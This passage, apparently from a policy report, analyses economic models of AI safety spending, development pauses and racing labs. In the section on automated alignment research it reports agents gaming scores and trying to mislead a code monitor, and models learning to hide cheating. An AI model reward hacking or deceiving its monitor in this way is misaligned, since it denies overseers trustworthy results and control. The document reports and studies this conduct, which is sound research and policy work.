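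Gan reports the risk with and without a 12-month pause for five levels of safety productivity. In the model, a larger safety share speeds up learning just as higher productivity does, so solving the formula for y(s) converts each productivity level into an equivalent safety share. The table shows the result when capability research stays at 50 percent and the share for customers changes to offset the change in the safety share.

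| Safety share | Learning rate, relative to baseline | Risk without a pause | Risk with a 12-month pause | Reduction from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 0.75 | 85.7% | 60.0% | 25.7 points |
| 5% | 1 | 75.0% | 40.0% | 35.0 points |
| 11.25% | 1.25 | 63.0% | 25.1% | 37.9 points |
| 20% | 1.5 | 51.1% | 15.3% | 35.8 points |
| 45% | 2 | 31.6% | 5.8% | 25.8 points |

In the fuller model, safety spending and the pause are complements up to a safety share of roughly 11 percent and substitutes above it. Raising the share from 5 to 11.25 percent cuts risk by 12.0 points without a pause and by 14.9 with one. Raising it from 20 to 45 percent cuts risk by 19.5 points without a pause but only 9.5 with one. In the simple worked example, too, the two were complements while most of the danger remained and substitutes later. The fuller model also gives a rough location for the turning point,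 which is only a little above Gan's baseline safety share if the AI Futures Project's judgements are right.

Whether pausing and safety investment are substitutes also depends on the scale of measurement here. In units of cumulative hazard, the reduction from the pause falls with every row, from 1.03 in the first to 0.32 in the last, so the two are substitutes throughout the table. The result differs on the probability scale because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. When catastrophe is very likely, even a large cut in hazard changes its probability little.

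Safety research substitutes for delay more strongly when development is already slow. When capability research gets half the computing power, a 10 percent rise in safety productivity lowers the value of another month of delay, measured in hazard, by 2 percent. When capability research gets 0.06 percent, the same rise lowers that value by a third. Better safety research therefore weakens the case for extending a near-halt much more than the case for starting to slow down.

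### What a lab does with an extra year

In the table above, a paused lab keeps its usual safety share, but it could also use the chips that the pause frees. After a year's growth in computing power, a lab can repeat its original development path with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent.

The next table compares five ways of finishing the takeoff period 12 months late at baseline productivity. The first figure comes from Gan's preprint on competing labs, and the others come from Gan's preprint on risk ceilings.

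| How the lab uses the year | Risk |
|---|---|
| Cuts capability research to 7.7% throughout, with safety at 5% | 47% |
| Stops for a year at the start, with safety at 5% | 40% |
| Stops for a year and moves capability chips to safety during the pause | 15% |
| Stops for a year with all chips in safety, then returns safety to 5% | 9% |
| Stops for a year with all chips in safety, then keeps all spare chips there | 2% |

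The delay is the same in every row, but the safety work done during it determines whether the remaining risk is 40 percent or 2 percent. A government that ordered a pause and made labs leave the freed chips idle would give up most of the possible benefit. Under the last plan, though, customers would get no service for 30 months.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Gan examines when a regulator can guarantee both that danger will never exceed a certain level and that development won't be so late that a rival catches up. He represents the first guarantee as a risk ceiling, a cap on the hazard per month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. He represents the second as a deadline, which requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

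Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. Even a lab that puts all its chips into safety learns only 2.74 times as fast as usual, so each halving takes 2.9 months. With c for the ceiling, the minimum time T is

T ≥ ln(h(1)/c) / (σ × y(1)) ≈ 4.05/0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

The 30-month deadline seems to leave ample time at baseline safety productivity, but if productivity is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) of that baseline, no policy can fulfill both promises.

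The actual requirement is stricter because the calculation leaves no chips for developing AI and ignores the step hazard. At full speed, the step hazard equals the state hazard, so including it adds one more halving. The plan in the last row of the table above satisfies both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of baseline. Gan leaves open whether any policy could do so when productivity is between 57 and 69 percent.

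When the ceiling is fixed, more productive safety research reduces the delay a lab needs to stay under it. The minimum delay is 12 months at baseline research productivity, 25 months at half that level and 52 months at a quarter. A regulator with a fixed safety standard would therefore probably regard safety research and delay as substitutes, even where more safety work would make each extra month of delay more useful. But if safety research achieves nothing, no delay is long enough to bring the final model under the ceiling.

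With a pause of fixed length or a fixed split of computing power, by contrast, the delay is known in advance, but the remaining risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Gan compares such rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. A pause that moves chips to safety lowers risk under all ten, by between 21 and 68 points. The ceiling lowers risk by as much as 74 points in one case but raises it by 24 in another. It slows development mostly near the end, when waiting is most dangerous.

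A monthly ceiling on hazard also allows a high total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 every month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The plans that satisfy the ceiling are much safer than that only because their hazard stays far below it most of the time.

### What safety costs customers and how much delay it causes

Extra computing power for safety can be taken from customers, which reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay development, or from capability research, which postpones better models. Growth in computing power shortens this delay, so halving capability research's share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period by only 4.1 months.

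Gan compares the two sources under a cap on customers' losses. In the main case, the cap is 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If customers provide all the extra chips at a constant rate, the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and risk falls from 75 to 57.7 percent without any delay. Doing more of the safety work early lowers risk to 51.0 percent for the same loss to customers, because early knowledge protects against nearly all the danger and customers lose less while models are still weak.

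Each percentage point taken from capability research for safety delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days. It removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new level. In this comparison, a slower pace makes safety spending more effective.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on whether customers can use more computing power. Once the takeoff period ends, capability research no longer needs its chips. If those chips can serve customers immediately, customers lose a lot from a delay, and at this budget a lab should take computing power from customers for safety. If customers can't use more than their usual 45 percent, they lose less from a delay, and the lab should slow research too. The best constant split is then 40.7 percent for capability research and 14.3 percent for safety, which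 lowers risk to 54.8 percent and causes a delay of about five weeks.

With a larger budget, a lab should slow down even in the first case. If the budget lets customers lose 69.1 percent of the value of their services, the best plan without delay leaves a risk of 30.0 percent. Allowing up to 2.8 months of delay reduces this to 21.1 percent. At that level of loss, customers have so little computing power left that taking more would hurt them badly, so slowing research becomes the less harmful way to make AI safer.

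Anthropic's actual spending may also support slowing research. According to Gan's reading of the company's stock market filing, at most 27 percent of its spending on computing power went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 percent is above the 64 percent research share at which Gan's model favours slowing research regardless of how many chips customers can use. But the 73 percent also includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be lower.

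Customers lose more from keeping both the ceiling and the deadline when the regulator knows less about how productive safety research will be. Gan calculates that a lab required to prepare for productivity as low as 69 percent of baseline gives up 13 percent of the value of its services over five years. If the regulator could rule out productivity below baseline, the lab could do 7.5 months of safety research before resuming development and would give up only 4.1 percent.

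### Several labs and two countries

The other two preprints add rivals to the same model. In Gan's version, when three labs race, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk. If the labs instead chose a common research share to maximise their joint payoff, they would almost stop capability research, takeoff would last 69 months, and the risk would fall to 6 percent. This result assumes the usual 5 percent safety share, so nearly all the improvement comes from giving safety researchers more time.

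Gan also models two countries, one six months ahead of the other. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent. If both pause for 12 months and continue safety research, the risk falls to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause reduces it to 7 percent. Extending the pause by another two years would reduce the risk by only 5.5 more percentage points, so the benefit of further delay shrinks once safety research has removed most of the danger.

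These figures are based on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one completes its takeoff period, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. If each country's development instead remains dangerous until that country finishes, the 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent risk. The trailing country accumulates safety knowledge only half as fast and still has to build the most dangerous systems itself. So a joint pause may achieve little unless the trailing country also does more safety work.

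### Earlier models of growth and slow adoption

Aschenbrenner's earlier *Existential Risk and Growth*, as Gan summarises it, models a society that divides its scientists between raising consumption and improving safety. If people care much less about extra consumption as they become richer, they move scientists towards safety. On these assumptions, a pause that also slowed economic growth would delay this shift and could reduce safety investment. In Gan's own model, the best plans put safety first instead, partly because the danger ends with the takeoff period.

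A 2026 paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner separates the risk that comes with time from the risk that comes with progress, much like the distinction between state and step hazard. They show that faster development can lower total risk if staying at the current level of technology is dangerous. This is the clearest argument that delay can cause harm, but Gan notes that their model treats technology as having only one dimension, so it can't represent a society that slows capability research while expanding safety research, which is what most supporters of a pause want.

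Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) gives a different reason to wait, which is that society learns about a technology's risks over time. In the model, gradual adoption is best because people can act on what they learn, so waiting can be valuable even without a safety budget. Safety research would substitute for some of the waiting if it could reveal the same dangers sooner, but would complement waiting if it helped people learn more from each year. Gan also cites a 2025 model by Gans in which people learn by adopting the technology, which generally favours moving faster.

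### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs are judgements, and other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower than 75 percent. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25 percent, an extra month is worth about a fifth as much to labs that put half their computing power into capability research. Delay still lowers risk, but the case for making large sacrifices to achieve it is weaker.

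Several assumptions favour early delay. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability development, and that labs follow the rules perfectly. In most of his calculations, lessons from weak models protect just as well against strong ones. Other assumptions are less favourable. Safety learning depends on the share of chips it receives, so a lab with a hundred times as many chips learns no faster at the same share, though real researchers may well learn faster with more chips.

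The level of risk may depend most on the assumption that danger ends with the takeoff period. When Gan assumes that some danger continues afterwards, the chance of catastrophe under the customer-funded plan with a constant 14.8 percent for safety rises to 99 percent. The takeoff period begins only once AI has fully automated software engineering, so the results don't directly measure the value of a pause that starts before then.

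Gan wrote all four preprints using the same central equations and mostly the same inputs, so they do not independently confirm one another. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all the output himself. An error in the shared model would affect all four preprints, and other economists have had little time to look for one because the preprints date only from November 2026.

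## Can more money, staff or computing power replace more time?

If a company could do two years of safety research in one by spending more, a government could ask for a bigger safety budget without slowing development. In Gan's model, this works only up to a point, because a lab that moves every chip to safety research still learns only 2.74 times as fast as usual. In practice, companies can finish some safety work sooner by hiring engineers or buying chips, but other work consists of steps that must be done in order.

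### Diminishing returns

Ten research teams working at the same time rarely achieve ten times as much as one. Several may try the same idea, and none can build on results the others haven't reached yet. Companies also tend to fund their most promising projects first, so extra money goes to weaker ones.

An invented example shows how expensive this can get. Suppose research output grows with the square root of computing power, so that C chips working for T years produce

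output = √C × T

Doubling the time doubles the output, but doubling the chips raises it by only about 41 percent. A company that wants to double its output without taking more time therefore needs four times the chips. The table applies this rule to a research programme that would take four years with 1,000 chips.

| Time allowed | Chips needed | Chip-years used |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1,000 | 4,000 |
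| 2 years | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 year | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 6 months | 64,000 | 32,000 |

If a company gives safety work 5 percent of its chips, raising the share to 20 percent could halve the time the work takes. Halving it again would require 80 percent, and a third halving would need more chips than the company has. Buying more chips would help, but capability researchers would probably get most of them.

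The square root is only an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. With no diminishing returns, twice the chips would make up for having half the time. If output grew with the fourth root of computing power, it would take sixteen times as many chips.

### Steps that have to wait

Researchers correct a model's behaviour by training the model, observing it, changing something and checking the result. They can't check a correction before making it, and often can't choose a good one before seeing what went wrong.

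Developers may also have to start over after checking a correction. Christiano (2026), a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A developer that sees less cheating after a correction therefore has to find out whether the model has stopped cheating or has become better at hiding it.

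Suppose one round of this work takes ten weeks. Six of those weeks shrink under the square-root rule as the company adds chips, but the other four don't, perhaps because testers are watching agents carry out long tasks. The company can complete about five rounds a year at first. Four times the chips would allow seven, and a hundred times the chips would allow eleven. No amount of computing power would allow more than thirteen, because each round would still take at least four weeks.

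Better methods might shorten those four weeks. If an hour-long test reliably predicted how an agent would behave over several days, researchers could run it instead of a longer test. But they would first have to compare the two, which takes time.

### Work that companies can speed up

Security repairs are easier to speed up because engineers can fix different servers at the same time. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects for a security sprint after the Hugging Face attack. It reassigned engineers to secure its systems with help from AI models.

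Even this kind of work may not finish in time. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He worries that China could otherwise steal a superintelligent system while it was still improving, and that American companies would then find it too risky to slow down. Hiring more security engineers would shorten the pause he wants, so in this case spending would replace some of the delay.

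Companies can also buy wider test coverage. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 independent runs:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 95%

With enough machines, testers can do all the runs at once. This works only if the test can produce the failure and the testers recognise it. Some tests also lose their value as models change. Brockman expects that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. A company could then buy a thousand times as many of those readings and still miss the unwritten computation.

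### How much do companies spend?

There is little public data on what companies spend on safety. OpenAI reportedly did not fulfill its 2023 pledge of 20 percent, and Gan's 5 percent is an assumption for his model, so neither figure shows current spending.

Companies' safety grades are easier to find than their safety budgets. Experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The table compares some of the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), with the winter grade first.

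| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ → C+ | B → C+ | D → D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ → C | B → C+ | D → D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C → C | C+ → C+ | D → D |
| Meta | D → D+ | D → D+ | F → F |
| xAI | D → F | D → D- | F → F |

Of the other four companies in the summer index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. All four got an F for existential safety. Some readers may discount the institute's judgement because it has campaigned for a pause. The winter index also used two fewer indicators, so small changes between the two indexes mean little.

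A low grade could reflect a small budget, a reluctance to publish, or a problem that nobody knows how to solve, so the index is a poor guide to what extra money would achieve. At least in risk assessment, though, Anthropic and OpenAI probably still have useful work to fund, since both got a B in the winter and only a C+ in the summer.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the institute, the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap across organisations more broadly. More organisations have adopted responsible AI policies and researchers have built new safety benchmarks, but this work isn't keeping pace with deployment.

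### How much would be worth spending?

Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, tries to answer the question in the title of his paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent.

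His baseline makes these assumptions:

- AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction if nobody spends anything on prevention. The danger comes at a single moment, ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Only people alive today count, and their lives are worth $10 million each.

If society spends a share s of GDP each year for T years, his equations imply that

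remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(sT)

The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, or about $13,000 per American, which lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, to 0.67 percent. That is an enormous sum for this reduction, and it is the best choice mostly because the value of a life is high.

Jones doesn't claim to know the inputs, so he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 percent of them, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Raising the maximum extinction risk from 2 percent to 10 percent increased the average to 20.7 percent. Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact right number.

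The paper is more useful here for how it treats time. The next table varies the number of years until the danger arrives and keeps the other baseline assumptions. The third column is the product of the first two.

| Years until the danger | Best yearly share of GDP | Total, in years of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 0.85 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 1.58 | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 2.04 | 0.62% |

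Jones notes that extra years of investment can make up for investing less each year, and society can even end up safer. In his model, higher annual spending can also make up for fewer years, because the remaining risk depends only on the total spent. Spending 20 percent of GDP for five years reduces risk exactly as much as spending 10 percent for ten.

Jones assumes, without testing it, that money can replace time. Under the square-root rule, rushed spending would achieve less. He also assumes that people will build the technology, and doesn't compare the cost of prevention with the cost of a pause.

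Even so, money and time start out as complements in his model. By the test in the opening worked example, they remain complements until total spending reaches about 1.4 times annual GDP. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would total only a tenth of annual GDP. So at any budget governments are likely to approve soon, a longer period would make each dollar of annual prevention spending more valuable.

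### Can AI systems do the research?

The most promising way to speed up safety research is to have AI systems do it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three work with Anthropic, and their automated researchers were agents running on its Claude Opus 4.8 model.

The agents tried to correct ten faults, one at a time, mostly in small open models:

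- Sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- Answering harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- Prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in data
- Power seeking
- Deception
- Hallucination, or making claims that a given source doesn't support
- Social bias
- Revealing private information
- Reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- Concealing uncertainty

For each fault, the work went as follows:

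1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five other agents each proposed a way to train the model and wrote a short paper about it.
3. A monitor read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.
5. The agents posted their results on a shared forum and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

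Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance it closed. They took the geometric mean of the scores from three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve performance on at least one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

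The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so somebody has to build several good tests first.

For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human method both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

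Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see their results and try again, while the people couldn't. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better with more time and resources. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

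An agent still cost far less per hour than a human researcher, at about $4 compared with $150. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips that trained the models, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the ten known faults are only a small part of what Anthropic's own training was meant to address.

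The agents also depended on one another's results. In one trial on sycophancy, removing the shared forum lowered the share of the gap they closed from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that researchers benefit from seeing earlier results before choosing what to try next.

### Would automation make delay unnecessary?

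A hopeful reading of the study is that a company can now do in two days what used to take months, and has little reason to slow down. The study makes this fairly plausible for faults that researchers can already measure.

Experiments may need to run longer, because Chen and colleagues point out that harder faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each of the 150 attempts took three days instead of an hour or two, five agents would need 90 days. A company with 150 sets of machines could run every attempt in three days, but no attempt could then build on another. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because results come more easily in capability research.

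The other objection is that people may not be able to trust the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets aside the possibilities that AI researchers sabotage the work or find no solution. It argues that automated research could still fail because alignment includes vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. The results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developer would then build the next system in the false belief that it was safe.

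Spending more wouldn't necessarily fix this, since a thousand copies of the same model may all make the same mistake. The agents in the experiment did use similar methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods had the target model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers.

Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight attempts, agents tried to mislead the monitor. The paper reports no methods from these attempts, but the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide their cheating. Researchers would have more trouble catching a system that tried harder.

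People could check the work themselves, but that takes time too. At an hour each, one person would need about 40 working weeks to get through the 1,601 short papers. An hour would probably be enough to understand a method, but the reader would be unlikely to find a subtle error in it.

The two readings therefore apply to different work. Automation can replace much of the time needed where a trustworthy test already exists, but the case for a pause rests mostly on dangers that have no such test, such as a highly capable system that behaves well until it has the power to resist correction. According to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper on undetected errors, thinks companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working once AI surpasses human level. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach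 has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find a solution while they are rapidly improving.

Automation would also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. In the earlier example based on Carlsmith's safety range, the frontier left the range after eight months. If AI made both safety and capabilities research three times as fast, the frontier would leave in less than three months. Safety researchers would be no further behind by then, but legislators and hospitals would have over five months less to prepare.

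### Is safety research already going as fast as it can?

OpenAI's Pachocki warned in November 2026 that AI could accelerate its own development as early as 2027 and outpace researchers' ability to monitor it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He wants developers to respect common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Under that rule, a company couldn't resume development merely by showing it had spent a lot on safety.

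His September warning about scaling at "maximum speed", in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), was about building more capable models. Saying that alignment research was already running at full speed would be a different and stronger claim. If that were true, extra money for alignment research would achieve nothing, and only slower development could give researchers more time at each level of capability.

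OpenAI's security sprint suggests that its safety work as a whole had not reached such a limit, since the company found a large group of engineers to move once it decided that security mattered more than their other projects. It is less clear whether OpenAI could speed up alignment research in the same way. A good security engineer can start fixing known vulnerabilities within days, but nobody can yet tell a new alignment researcher what needs fixing in a superintelligent system.

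## Does better safety work make competing developers slow down or speed up?

Even if companies can speed up safety research, the benefit depends on how they and their rivals use the results. A developer that learns to make a risky AI system safer can release the same system at lower risk, or build a more powerful one and accept about the same risk. Models of a single developer, such as Gan's basic model, leave out this response.

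Risk compensation means that people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. A cyclist with a helmet may ride a little faster. Helmets and seatbelts usually still provide most of their protection, but Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that AI could be different because a company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and overtake its rivals, which then have a reason to accept more risk too. This competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough.

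If a company already builds the most powerful system it can, it cannot respond to better safety methods by building a more powerful one, so the methods make its systems safer. Safety research may therefore help most reliably at the companies that care least about safety, because they are not limiting their systems' power out of caution.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

An early formal model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

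- A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses its precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

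Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1, two teams at maximum enmity each take half the possible precautions, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five such teams face a risk of 80 percent. If two teams have only half the enmity, they take full precautions and the risk is zero.

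The model has no term for safety knowledge, but a simple extension can add one. Suppose research multiplies the danger from missing precautions by k, so that the winner causes a disaster with probability k(1 − s). Skimping then costs a team less, so every team skimps more. As long as teams still take some precautions, the balance becomes

risk of disaster = 1 − kμ/(en)

which rises as k falls. Once precautions reach zero, the risk is simply k. The table applies this to two teams with μ = 1.

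| Danger with no precautions, k | Precautions, e = 1 | Risk, e = 1 | Precautions, e = 0.5 | Risk, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.75 | 20% |
| 67% | 0 | 67% | 0.50 | 33% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 25% | 0 | 25% |

For the bitter rivals, research that halves the danger of skimping on precautions doesn't reduce the risk, because they respond by dropping their precautions altogether. Only a larger improvement reduces it. The friendlier rivals were already taking full precautions, so making skimping less dangerous leaves them worse off in every case in the table.

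These results are probably too pessimistic. Modeling Cooperation thinks a net rise in risk is highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a particular rule for who wins the race and a safety improvement that applies at every level of performance. The extension relies on similar assumptions. Competition seems more likely to offset part of a safety improvement than to increase overall risk.

### When a safer technology tempts rivals to use it

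Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a similar result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. In their model, rivals can wait.

1. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. In every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level.
2. Each state then decides whether to wait or to use some version of the technology. It can use any version up to its own level of knowledge.
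3. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but it is also more dangerous because the state understands it less well. A state that has reached level 3 can no longer cause a disaster.
4. The race ends when one state wins or a disaster happens. A disaster costs both states 1, while losing costs a state e, which is less than 1.

Safety research can make the most powerful available version of AI less dangerous. This lowers the risk if two competing states were going to use that version anyway. But if they had been using a weaker version out of caution, the improvement may lead them to switch. Stafford and colleagues prove that, when the weaker version is moderately effective and safe enough, there is a threshold at which both states switch and the overall risk jumps.

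The next table shows the model's solution for two states that are both at the second stage of knowledge. The inputs come from one of the draft's examples, in which the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it.

| Danger of the most powerful version | Overall risk, moderate enmity (e = 0.3) | Overall risk, high enmity (e = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 9% |
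| 30% | 9% | 32% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 8% | 8% | 8% |

At moderate enmity, the states switch to the most powerful version once its danger falls below about 21 percent. Safety research that cuts the danger from 30 to 20 percent therefore more than doubles the overall risk. Researchers would have to cut the danger to about 8 percent to leave the world safer than it was at 30 percent. At high enmity, the states are already using the most powerful version at 30 percent, so the same research reduces the overall risk by about a third.

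So better safety knowledge fails to lower total risk when rivals had been holding back a dangerous system and the improvement is just large enough to make them release it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a result until it makes a powerful technology much safer, or work on making a weaker version safer instead. That advice would be hard to follow in AI, since nobody knows how large an improvement would prompt a release. Companies also seldom leave a finished model unused for long. If they are already releasing nearly everything they can build, the high-enmity column fits better, and safety research lowers total risk.

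The draft also finds that a state that has fallen behind may take more risks than one that is level with its rival, if it badly wants to win and has a realistic chance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) offers some support. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's previous choice. People playing a game have much less to lose than AI companies, but the pattern suggests that a careful leader's precautions won't keep its rivals careful.

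### When firms hold back without government

In September 2026, after Amodei's first essay on pacing, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when profit-seeking companies would slow down on their own. Their paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, models two firms that each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time.

A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below it. If either firm goes above it, both face a hazard λ, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profit at the rate

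exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

Pacing here means that both firms stay exactly on the threshold and advance at speed g. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and firms base their decisions only on current capabilities and the state of safety, the results are:

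- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Neither would keep to a permanent joint slowdown, because a firm that races is sure to do better than it would by pacing, whatever its rival does.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and constant racing can't. The danger is then high enough for a leader to gain from slowing down briefly even against a rival that never does.

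In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, so it doesn't slow down. Both firms can keep pacing if each expects any breach to start a permanent race.

The next table sets α = 2 and β = 1, as in their examples, and shows what happens at a hazard of 0.3.

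| Speed of safety progress, g | Pacing can last if λ is at least | Racing can last if λ is at most | Outcome at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress makes firms more willing to hold back, which is the opposite of risk compensation. When the threshold rises almost as fast as firms can develop AI, they give up little growth by staying at it. They also develop AI faster than they would if they were keeping pace with slower safety research. Lowering the hazard, however, makes firms less willing to hold back. With g at 0.8, a hazard of 0.5 rules out constant racing, and a hazard of 0.1 rules out lasting restraint.

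Whether safety work encourages restraint may therefore depend on what it achieves. A proven method for aligning stronger models would raise the threshold, so developers would have more to gain from waiting for it. Better ways of containing escaped agents would mostly make crossing the threshold less dangerous, so developers might worry less about crossing it. Many safety projects probably do some of both.

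Even when the firms want pacing, it requires the leader to let its follower catch up. If safety is far enough behind, the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the danger.

Secrecy makes pacing harder too. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide new capabilities before deploying them. A firm could race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't undo after discovering it. Under their formula, with g at 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.9, pacing can survive if firms can hide capabilities for up to 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a firm at full speed needs to raise its capability by 1. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. So if safety work makes racing less dangerous, companies need to know much more quickly what their rivals are doing for pacing to survive.

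Embedded evaluators could shorten this delay by reporting on unreleased models. However, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

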